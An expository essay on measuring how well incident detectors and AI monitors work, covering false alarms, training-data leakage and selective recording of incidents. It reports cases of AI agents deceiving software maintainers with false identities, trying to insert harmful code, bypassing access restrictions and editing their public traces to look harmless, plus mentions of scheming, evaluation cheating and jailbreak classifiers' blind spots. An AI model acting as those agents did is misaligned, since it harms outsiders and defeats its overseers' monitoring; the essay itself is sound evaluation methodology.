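AISLE's first test didn't pair vulnerable code with repaired versions. After Fort published it, a reader, Chase Brower, reported that one of the small models still flagged the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times on each version of the function. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. Many of the false alarms were based on the idea that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, which is impossible because the variable can't hold negative numbers.

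A flag was therefore 1.5 times as likely on the vulnerable function as on the repaired one (18/18 divided by 12/18). In the follow-up with the scanning tool, the models flagged the vulnerable file in 13 of 18 runs and reported the same flaw in the repaired file in 1 of 18, a ratio of 13. The two tests used partly different models, but GPT-OSS-20B was in both. It wrongly flagged the repaired code in all three runs of the first test and in none with the tool. Counting only catches would make the tool look harmful, because the catch rate fell from 100% to 72%.

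Testers can also count how often a detector gets both halves of a pair right. A detector that flags inputs at random with probability *p* will flag the incident and pass its twin with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The six models in AISLE's first test got 6 of 18 pairs right, or 33%. Half of those came from GPT-OSS-120B, which got all three of its pairs right.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues counted a pair as solved only if the model reasoned correctly about both halves, and the best of their ten models solved fewer than 30% of pairs. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but identified the real cause in less than 10%. Such pairs are now common in benchmarks. *DREA* (2026), for instance, introduces a benchmark of real Python flaws and their repairs, and also checks whether the model's explanation matches the documented flaw.

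A repaired twin can still contain other bugs. Fort's later scan found two more in the same part of FreeBSD, one of which a maintainer has confirmed, so a report about repaired code may be correct. That is a good reason to count only reports of the original flaw, as Fort did. But his count then leaves out false reports of any other flaw, so 1 in 18 isn't the tool's false alarm rate on the file.

For an AI agent, a twin could be a transcript of the same task in which the agent behaved properly. Editing the harmful action out of the original transcript is quicker than running the task again, but it may leave a gap that the detector can learn to recognise. A second run avoids this problem, although the two transcripts will differ in other ways too.

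### False alarms in ordinary use

Twins are a demanding test because they look so much like incidents. Most of the inputs a detector handles in real use look nothing like incidents, so the tester also needs a large random sample of ordinary inputs to estimate how many false alarms the detector will raise.

Detectors with nearly the same recall on past incidents can differ greatly in the share of their warnings that are false, and replaying the incidents alone doesn't reveal this. On 110 known flaws in C and C++ code, Li and colleagues measured a recall of 60% for Codex and 59% for Claude Code. They then ran both agents on the latest versions of nine software projects and modules. Codex raised 22 warnings, of which 9% were false, while Claude Code raised 54, of which 74% were false. Codex also did the labelling, including of its own warnings, but when the researchers checked 621 labels from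 the wider study by hand, 94% were correct.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a company runs a monitor on 10 million transcripts, of which 100 contain real incidents. The monitor has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, both of which sound excellent. It produces

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 catches, and
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

The precision is 95 / 10,095, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would read roughly 106 flagged transcripts for each real incident. At five minutes each, reading all 10,095 would take about 840 hours.

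Higher recall would help little, since even a perfect score would catch only 5 more incidents. For at least half the flags to be real, the monitor could raise at most 95 false alarms in 10 million transcripts, a false alarm rate of about 0.001%. A second check on the flagged transcripts is often the easiest way to get close to this. If it kept 90% of the incidents the monitor caught and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 real incidents and 100 false alarms would remain. Recall would fall from 95% to about 86%, so the replay should include the second check.

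A false alarm rate this low takes a lot of data to establish. If a detector flags none of *n* randomly chosen harmless inputs, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/*n*. Zero false alarms on 3,000 ordinary transcripts would support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, but a claim of 0.001% would need about 300,000 transcripts. If the detector flags none of 100 harmless twins, that only shows that its rate on similar inputs is below about 3%, and a 3% rate would mean 300,000 false alarms on 10 million transcripts.

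Many detectors give each input a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more incidents but also raises more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. A sensible approach is to decide how many flags the reviewers can handle, set the threshold on ordinary inputs to produce about that many, and then replay the incidents. If the reviewers can read 1,000 flags from the 10 million transcripts, the detector can flag no more than 0.01% of them. An incident that scores just below the threshold counts as a miss, even if the detector ranked it above almost everything else.

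After the replays, Fort ran AISLE's tool on about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files without telling it where to look. Hundreds of findings passed the tool's own checks, but many were wrong. He sorted them by confidence and closely reviewed only the top 30 to 40. Several were real bugs, including a memory error that had apparently been in the code for about 26 years. These finds are better evidence of the tool's ability than the replays, because nobody at AISLE could have steered it towards bugs they didn't know about. They don't measure its recall, though, and Fort doesn't report where the original FreeBSD flaw would have ranked in such a scan. If it had ranked 200th, the replay would still have counted it as a catch, even though Fort wouldn't have closely reviewed the warning.

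## Checking whether the detector has already seen the incidents

A tester can remove every hint from the input and still overestimate a detector, because the detector may have received information about the incidents before the test. That information can reach it in four ways.

### Routes of leakage

The underlying model's training data may have included the incident, so the detector can recall the fault instead of finding it. A news story about the outage may be enough for this, even if the exact test input was not in the training data.

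A developer may also have used the incidents to tune the detector's prompt, rules or threshold. Suppose a monitor misses 6 of 20 known incidents, and its developer adds a sentence to the prompt about each of the 6. The monitor may now catch all 20, but that is poor evidence about the twenty-first. Even tuning a single number can make a large difference. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, describe a detector of attacks on language models and score it by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

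F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is 1 if the detector makes no mistakes and 0 if it catches nothing. Raising GuardNet's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 on 50 test prompts from 0.77 to 0.92, with the same model and prompts. Neves and colleagues themselves warn against choosing the threshold on the final test set.

The training data may contain near-copies of the incidents. Attackers reuse a jailbreak template with a new request at the end, and programmers repeat the same mistake in several files. If some versions are in the training data and others are in the test, the detector only needs to recognise the pattern they share. Exact copies have a similar effect. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) measured this effect by training a small model to find security flaws and deliberately adding test cases to its training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11,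 and adding more raised it further, almost in proportion.

Finally, someone may have based the definition of an incident on the same cases used in the test. For example, a team might read 30 worrying transcripts, write a definition of sabotage that fits all of them, put it in the monitor's prompt and test the monitor on the same 30. The prompt would then describe the test cases. The definition may also exclude kinds of sabotage the team hasn't seen, so the monitor can miss those without lowering its score.

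### The guardrail study

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable jailbreak classifiers on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the model's training data, but says the study can't prove this.

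These percentages measure accuracy across both harmful and harmless prompts, and about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. That difference doesn't explain the gap, because Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

The new prompts were also subtler, which is a bigger problem. A typical prompt from one of the public collections is an outright request for a phishing email or a guide to hacking a company. Many of the new prompts present the request as business or academic research. Some are arguably harmless, so a classifier that lets them through may be working as intended. For example, one is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and another is a request for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died.

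The classifiers with the smallest gaps weren't clearly better either:

| Classifier | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Wrong on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |

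Young suggests that the last two may be better choices against new attacks. But they misjudged more than a third of the harmless prompts, and a classifier that flags too much has an advantage on a set in which 135 of 145 prompts count as harmful.

A tester would need new prompts as blunt as the public ones to tell whether Qwen3Guard did worse on Young's new prompts because they were unfamiliar or because they were subtler. If it caught 90% of the blunt new prompts too, subtle wording would explain most of the fall. If it caught only 35%, familiarity with the public prompts would be the more likely explanation. Only 20 of Young's new prompts were in the categories for directly dangerous requests and open attempts to override instructions, which is too few to settle the question. The study is a good reason not to expect Qwen3Guard to score 91% on new attacks, but only weak evidence that it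 had memorised the old ones.

### The GuardNet comparison

Neves and colleagues report an even larger fall for a small detector called protectai-v2, from an F1 of 1.000 on their 50 prompts to 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

However, the two tests measured different kinds of detection. The set of 50 included jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts instructions to change what a model does. JBB-Behaviors has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and the examples Young prints from it are plain requests with no trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, as one would expect from a detector of tricks that neither group contained. General-purpose language models, which can classify requests as harmful or harmless,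 did much better, and the best had an F1 of 0.83.

The zero also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues describe their F1 scores as the best over a range of thresholds. A threshold low enough to flag everything would catch all 100 harmful requests with a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67, so the range they tried for protectai-v2 can't have gone that low. GuardNet itself scored 0.71 on this benchmark, only slightly better than flagging everything would, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

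The detector protectai-v2 is also unlikely to have memorised the 50 prompts themselves, because a language model generated them for a private test set. Its training data may still have contained similar attacks, since the language model could have reproduced well-known patterns, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge. But a fall from 1 to 0 between two different tasks is very poor evidence that it did.

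### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Research on AI forecasters offers better evidence of leakage. To avoid waiting for future events, researchers often backtest a model by asking it about past events as if the outcomes were still unknown. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2022 football World Cup. A model that names Argentina as the winner today is probably using reports written after the tournament. The problem grows with each new model, because its training data is more recent and may contain the answers to questions that were safe for older models.

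Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) demonstrated such memory directly in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the price at one point more than quadrupled, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%, even though the prompt included no news. For dates after December 2023, when its training data ended, the model almost always answered "unknown".

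Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 201 questions about events before all the models' training cutoffs and 276 about events after them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the older and newer questions. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because about 98% of it contained no explicit reference to later events.

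The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This reversal is fairly strong evidence of leakage, although DeepSeek's later training data would also have given it more background that a real forecaster could legitimately use.

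Even a partial memory can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull on the forecast towards the true outcome. If the honest forecast is *p*, the outcome is *y* and the strength of the pull is *w*, the forecast becomes (1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*. The Brier score is then

(1 − *w*)² × (*p* − *y*)².

With *w* = 0.5, the forecast moves only halfway to the truth, but the Brier score falls by 75%.

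They then planted leakage on purpose by training two copies of a model on the same documents about forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy had no advantage on questions with no such documents, and its advantage grew steadily with the number of documents per question, up to 64. At 64, the advantage was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. If leakage affects detectors in a similar way, testers should be most suspicious of a detector's most impressive catches, the incidents that other detectors miss.

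### Checks on past and newly written cases

The easiest check is to compare the date when each incident became public with the underlying model's training cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in Java code, does this for each model, labelling flaws published before the cutoff "risky" and later ones "clean". A clean date is more informative than a risky one, which shows only that leakage was possible, but stated cutoffs aren't always reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to give the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. They note that the model might have guessed the date from earlier reports, but still recommend using its release date as the strict limit, or allowing a few months after the stated cutoff. A clean date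 also doesn't rule out leakage through tuning, because the developer may have rewritten the detector's prompt after the incident became public.

The next step is for developers to search their own prompts, worked examples and tuning data for exact and near copies of the incidents. They can rarely search the underlying model's training data, so they need indirect methods. Evertz and colleagues asked seven models to complete 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from PrimeVul, a public collection of security flaws, given the first half of each. No model completed any of them correctly or nearly correctly. The researchers also searched a web archive commonly used for training and found no pages from the projects concerned. These results make it unlikely that the models had memorised the text word for word, but a model might still recognise a flaw whose code it can't reproduce.

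Finding a copy of an incident in the training data also doesn't prove that the detector learned the answer from it. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) examined Linux flaws that also appeared in public training collections. In 84% of the overlapping samples, they found nothing that a model could usefully have memorised, for instance because the collection didn't contain the vulnerable function itself.

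Another indirect method is to give the model only a label for the case and check whether it gives the right answer. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of AI agents that check warnings from code scanners, tried this with file names from a public benchmark. Three models predicted whether each file contained a flaw, and all were right about half the time, as expected by chance. This is mild evidence that the models had not memorized the answers, but a file name may be too weak a cue for a model to recall the code.

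A score above chance doesn't prove that a model remembers the answers either. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models whose training data ended too early to include the answers still reached an AUC of up to 0.64. AUC is the probability that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models had apparently learned general patterns about dates and eras. A better baseline than 0.5 is therefore the score of a model that can't have seen the answers.

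Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is a much weaker check for leakage than it looks, though many testers use it. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known after each model's cutoff, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, probably because they knew more relevant background about the months just after their cutoff. A detector's score could fall for the same reason, or because the incidents changed, as jailbreaks do. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because leakage could hide a real difference in difficulty.

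A sudden drop in a detector's score at its training cutoff is better evidence that it has already seen the earlier incidents than a gradual decline is. Zhang and Stadie looked for such a drop in 1,055 dated programming problems, using newer models to account for changes in difficulty. GPT-4o's success rate fell by about 9 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by a similar amount at its own. Neither model's rate dropped significantly at the other dates they tried. Fifty incidents would usually be too few to reveal a drop of this size.

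In some tests, leakage seems to have made no difference. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models on code from before and after the start of 2025, and average accuracy was 44.3% on the older code and 44.7% on the newer. But the best model was right only 52.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. We can't tell from models this weak whether leakage helps a good detector. *Sifting the Noise* is more encouraging, because one agent had an F1 of 95.5% on flaws dated 10 to 12 months after its model's cutoff, drawn from five projects. When a detector does this well on clean cases, the tester hardly needs to know how much leakage raised its score on older ones.

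A tester can also alter details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of functions, companies and people, or the wording of a prompt. If the detector then misses the incident, it was probably relying on those details, although a clumsy alteration might also have removed useful information. If it still catches the incident, it may have found the fault or recognised the incident from the rest of the text. Gao, Jiang and Yan note that masking names removes some cues and leaves others. A related method looks for signs of memorisation in a model's answers to reworded questions. It fails when memorisation is complete, because the model then gives the remembered answer however the tester words the question.

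To check for near-copies, a developer can hold out whole families of incidents, such as all jailbreaks that use one template or all outages from one component. The developer trains the detector on the other families and tests it only on the one left out. A random split would put members of the same family in both the training and test sets. Neves and colleagues cite a study of malicious-prompt classifiers in which ordinary splits inflated AUC by up to 8.4 points, compared with leaving out one dataset at a time. The first version of GuardNet did well on data like its training set, but its F1 was only 0.46 on a dataset from another source. Holding out a family requires control of the training data, so a developer can't do it for a model that it rents from another company.

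Testers can avoid this problem by writing new private cases, because those exact cases can't have been in anyone's training data. The new cases may still resemble public ones, particularly if a language model wrote them. They may also be harder or easier than real incidents, as the guardrail study illustrates, so testers should match them to the old cases in subtlety and length. Once the developer uses a set to improve the detector, that set is no longer new.

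### Forward tests

A forward test scores a detector only on incidents that happen after the developer has fixed its model version, prompt, threshold and tools, and the definition of an incident. Nobody can train or tune a detector on an incident that hasn't happened, so the test removes all four routes of leakage. Some later incidents will resemble old ones, which can help the detector, but it will have the same advantage in real use. The equivalent test for forecasters uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard.

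During the test, the detector can run silently on live inputs, without blocking anything, while the developer stores every verdict with its date. When somebody later records an incident, the tester checks whether the detector had flagged it in time. The stored verdicts also show how often the detector flags ordinary inputs, which helps estimate the false alarm rate.

The main drawback is that this takes a long time. A company with ten relevant incidents a year would need almost three years to collect 29, and the detector would have to catch all of them to support a recall of at least 90%. By then the company would probably have replaced the model.

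A forward test doesn't remove selective recording, because people still have to notice the new incidents and write them down. If the invented company again records only 40 of its 100 harmful changes, its reviewer could again score 80% while catching only 60% of all the harmful changes. The error could be larger if engineers also discover incidents by reading the reviewer's flags, because the incidents the reviewer misses would be less likely to be recorded.

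### When recognising old incidents is the aim

A developer may legitimately want a detector that recognises known incidents. Software teams routinely run regression tests to check that an old failure has not returned, even though the programmers already know about it. Attackers copy published jailbreaks, so a detector that reliably catches familiar ones is useful even if it does badly on new ones. Young makes the same allowance for Qwen3Guard, which "excels" against known attack patterns.

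Leakage is harmless in a regression test, but the developer should expect a score close to 100% and investigate every miss. If an updated detector catches 48 of 50 incidents that the previous version caught, the two new misses matter more than the score of 96%. The test should also include small variations on each incident, since an attacker can easily change a few words.

An incident can count once in the forward test, as a catch or a miss, and then move to the regression set, where the developer is free to use it for tuning. After that, it should no longer count towards an estimate of how well the detector handles new incidents.

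## Asking which incidents were recorded

Even when a detector has never seen the test incidents, a tester can score it only on incidents that somebody recorded. Some kinds of incident are more likely to be recorded than others, and this selective recording can make the detector's score too high or too low.

### From event to record

After an incident happens, it must pass five more steps before anyone can use it in a test. It must have a visible effect, and somebody must notice that effect, report it and confirm its cause. The organisation must then keep the evidence. The chances of passing each step multiply, so modest differences at each step produce a large difference overall. An incident with an 87% chance of passing each step has about a 50% chance of entering the record (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), while one with a 55% chance at each step has about a 5% chance.

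In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own tests about three days after the incident began. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise in which AI agents with internet access tried to break into simulated computer networks. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents also acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive the project's maintainers.

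Some of this was visible from the start. A maintainer refused the code, and somebody challenged it publicly while the agent was still running. But outsiders had no obvious way to know the code came from a government test, and AISI doesn't mention any reports from them. It learned of the problem on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected data leaving through an anonymity network. The agent was using that network to get round access restrictions, so the alarm reacted to a side effect of the attack. An agent that did the same harm over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alarm, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

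Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using an automated scan of the transcripts and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. The runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers in UK government hacking*. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the same events could be recorded as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. The agent had also edited some of its public activity to look harmless, which would have misled anyone who relied on the public traces instead of AISI's logs.

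The review covered every run, including those that set off no alarm, so it gives a much more complete record than the alarm did. AISI had not searched its earlier tests this way, but The Record reports that it has begun scanning about 40,000 past samples for similar behaviour.

A first search can also miss incidents. Anthropic (2026) scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident there, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reading the 9.2 million selected in the first stage. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The list of severe cases is now more likely to be complete, but a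 monitor evaluated in early August would have been tested on only three of the four incidents.

### How large the error is

Let *s* be an incident's chance of being recorded and *r* its chance of being detected, and let E stand for the average over all real incidents. Recall is then E[*r*]. In the record, each incident counts in proportion to its chance of getting there, so retrospective recall is E[*sr*] / E[*s*]. The difference between the two is

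retrospective recall − recall = E[*sr*] / E[*s*] − E[*r*] = (E[*sr*] − E[*s*]E[*r*]) / E[*s*] = Cov(*s*, *r*) / E[*s*].

The covariance, Cov(*s*, *r*), is positive if the incidents that people tend to record are also the ones the detector tends to catch, and negative if the opposite is true. The score is right only when *s* and *r* are uncorrelated. (The formula describes the average result over many possible records, and assumes that recording an incident doesn't itself change the detector's chance of flagging it.)

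An incomplete record is therefore not necessarily a biased one. If every incident had the same 5% chance of being recorded, the covariance would be zero and the only problem would be the small number of cases. The trouble starts when the chances differ, as in this invented example:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being recorded | 50% | 5% | |
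| Chance of being detected | 90% | 20% | |
| Recorded | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Recorded and detected | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| All detected | 180 | 160 | 340 |

The detector catches 98 of the 140 recorded incidents (70%) but only 340 of all 1,000 incidents (34%), a gap of 36 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap. The covariance is 0.098 − 0.14 × 0.34 = 0.0504, and dividing it by 0.14, the share of incidents recorded, gives 0.36.

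More reporting doesn't necessarily make the score more accurate. If people recorded twice as many incidents of both kinds, the record would contain 200 conspicuous and 80 quiet ones, and the detector would still score 70%. The score depends on how much more likely people are to record a conspicuous incident than a quiet one, so it becomes more accurate only if the number of quiet incidents they record grows by a larger factor than the number of conspicuous ones.

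Selective recording can also make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a second detector catches 60% of both kinds of incident. Its score on the record is 60%, 10 points below the first detector's. But it catches 600 of the 1,000 incidents, while the first catches 340. Testing both detectors on the same list doesn't remove this error, because the list favours the detector that is better at catching conspicuous incidents.

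### Records of what earlier checks missed

When a company tests an AI code reviewer on bugs that got past its human reviewers, the score is often too low rather than too high. Suppose programmers write 900 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. Human reviewers stop 95% of the easy bugs and 20% of the hard ones, which leaves 45 easy and 80 hard. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of easy bugs and 15% of hard ones would catch about 40.5 of the 45 and 12 of the 80, for a score of 52.5 out of 125, or 42%. On all 1,000 bugs, it would catch 810 easy and 15 hard ones, or 82.5%.

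As with the CRBugBench figures, the lower score is the right one for a company that wants to add the AI to human review, and the higher one for a company that wants to replace its human reviewers.

The 42% score applies if the company eventually finds all 125 remaining bugs. In practice it will find some kinds more often than others, so both forms of selection affect the same record. Suppose users notice 80% of the remaining easy bugs, because they fail in obvious ways, and 30% of the hard ones. The record then contains 36 easy and 24 hard bugs, and the AI reviewer catches 36 of these 60, or 60%. That score overstates what the AI would add to human review and understates what it would catch alone. Nobody could calculate either error from the record alone.

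### Hospital incident reports

To measure selective recording, somebody has to look for incidents without relying on the record. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for hospitals. Its January 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only an estimated 14% of the events in which medical care harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

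The investigators started from a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' files for signs of harm, and doctors then read the medical records of the 420 cases they flagged. They identified 302 harmful events. The investigators asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event, and received answers about 293, of which staff had reported 40.

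Those 40 were far from a random selection. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. They had also reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, so testing a detector only on severe incidents would not have avoided selective recording in these hospitals. A detector that caught only the 40 reported events would score 100% on the hospitals' record, but its recall across all events would be 14%.

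The hospitals' administrators believed that staff had not seen most of the unreported events as reportable. In some cases nobody had made an obvious error, and in others the harm was a known side effect. About 5% of all the events produced symptoms only after the patient had gone home. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. Administrators also worried that under-reporting drew resources towards sudden events such as falls and away from harm that develops slowly, such as blood clots.

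The HHS Office of Inspector General warns that 14% could be too low because hospitals may have failed to produce some reports, partly because two years had passed. But the doctors could find only harm that had left a trace in a patient's records, and they read only the cases that had passed the first screening. Both limits suggest the true number of events was higher, which would make the share of events reported smaller.

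Legal duties to report do little about incidents that nobody has noticed. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* covers a follow-up by the same office, which estimated that 12% of the harmful events met state reporting requirements but that hospitals had reported only 1%. The office explained that hospitals had mostly failed to identify the events, rather than neglecting to report ones they knew about.

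### Public lists of AI incidents

Nobody has checked a public list of AI incidents against a full review of this kind, but there is good evidence that the lists are very incomplete. By the spring of 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most of these contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching systematically. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

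The database's contents also depend on where its editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and the rest of southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. These searches contributed to the 109 incidents added to the database between February and April. A sudden rise in Balkan incidents in the database could therefore reflect an editor's searches rather than any change in the Balkans.

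Mengesha and colleagues tried to compare the number of recorded incidents with the actual number for one kind of harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both about individual suicides, but estimated that US users had about 2.4 million such conversations that year. They based this estimate on OpenAI's data on how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, and assumed that other chatbots were similar. The estimate is very rough, but even if it were a hundred times too high, there would have been 24,000 such conversations and only two entries.

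The comparison suggests that a bad reply usually enters the database only if somebody is physically harmed afterwards. It doesn't mean that the database missed 2.4 million deaths, since most of those conversations presumably didn't end in one. News stories about deaths that follow chatbot conversations often describe thousands of messages. These long exchanges might be easier for a detector to catch than a single bad reply, because they contain more evidence, or harder, because the danger builds up gradually. Either way, a detector's score on the two entries would be a poor guide to how well it would do on the rest of the conversations.

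These lists under-represent slow harm partly because it rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 recorded incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion as examples. Every incident in the study came from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

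Technical misbehaviour by AI agents is also likely to be missing. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users or developers don't share. It argues that news outlets favour novel and emotional stories or serious, measurable harm, so they are unlikely to cover an agent that quietly breaks its instructions without hurting anyone. Such incidents may be the most useful ones for a developer who wants to test a monitor of AI agents.

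The chance that an incident is recorded also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI produces more incident reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that media attention shifts between themes such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Better monitoring also makes an organisation more likely to record its own incidents. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI now watches its evaluations as they run, so it is more likely to notice behaviour like that of July.

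Such changes can alter a detector's score even if the detector and the incidents stay the same. In the example with 1,000 incidents, suppose the press loses interest and people record only 20% of the conspicuous incidents instead of 50%. The record then contains 40 incidents of each kind, and the detector catches 36 + 8 = 44 of the 80. Its score falls from 70% to 55%, although its recall across all 1,000 incidents is still 34%. A tester comparing incidents from before and after a model's training cutoff could easily mistake this fall for a sign of leakage.

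### Records made by a detector

Selective recording is most extreme when a detector produced the record. Suppose a company compiles its list of incidents by having people check everything its current monitor flags. The check removes false alarms but doesn't add the incidents the monitor missed. If the monitor always gives the same answer for the same incident, it will score 100% on this list, however few incidents it catches overall. In the formula, *s* equals *r* for every incident, so the error is Var(*r*) / E[*r*], which equals 1 − recall.

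If the list contains only incidents the old detector caught, a new detector's score on it measures agreement with the old one. Suppose there were 100 real incidents and the old detector caught 50. A new detector catches 70, including 30 of those 50. It scores 60% on the list while the old one scores 100%, so the company might reject the better detector. The company might also count the new detector's other 40 catches as false alarms because they aren't on the list.

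Many records are partly of this kind. In the analysis of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. If a single monitor had supplied all the automated reports, it would score at least 61.7% on that record, even if it caught only a small share of real incidents. Companies' counts of misuse have a related problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the number of accounts Anthropic bans reflects how much it invests in detection, so a rise in bans doesn't necessarily mean more misuse.

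*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how AISI used a language model as a monitor to count how often other models broke the rules of its security tests. AISI tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and it reports the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The examples found by hand are a useful check because they didn't come from the monitor, but they can still be unrepresentative, since people may also overlook the subtlest cheating.

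Facebook's figures for hate speech show how misleading a record made largely by a detector can be. Meta's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines the company's "proactive rate" as the share of the hate speech it removed that its systems had found before any user reported it. The rate was 23.6% at the end of 2017. By October 2021 it was over 97%, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021).

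The rate is a percentage of the posts that Facebook removed, which are only a fraction of the hate speech on the site. According to an internal document, the company was deleting less than 5% of all hate speech posted there by one estimate, and closer to 3% by earlier, more rigorous ones. Kissane quotes this passage in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, from the material that the former employee Frances Haugen gave to the US financial regulator. For violence and incitement, the share deleted was around 0.6% according to the same document, while Facebook's published proactive rate was 96.7%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021).

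Both kinds of figure can be true at once. Kissane gives the example of 2,000 hateful posts, of which Facebook removes 5%, or 100. If its systems find 95 of those and users report the other 5, the proactive rate is 95%, but the systems' recall is 95 out of 2,000, or 4.75%. Facebook could raise the proactive rate to 100% by ignoring users' reports, although it would then remove less hate speech.

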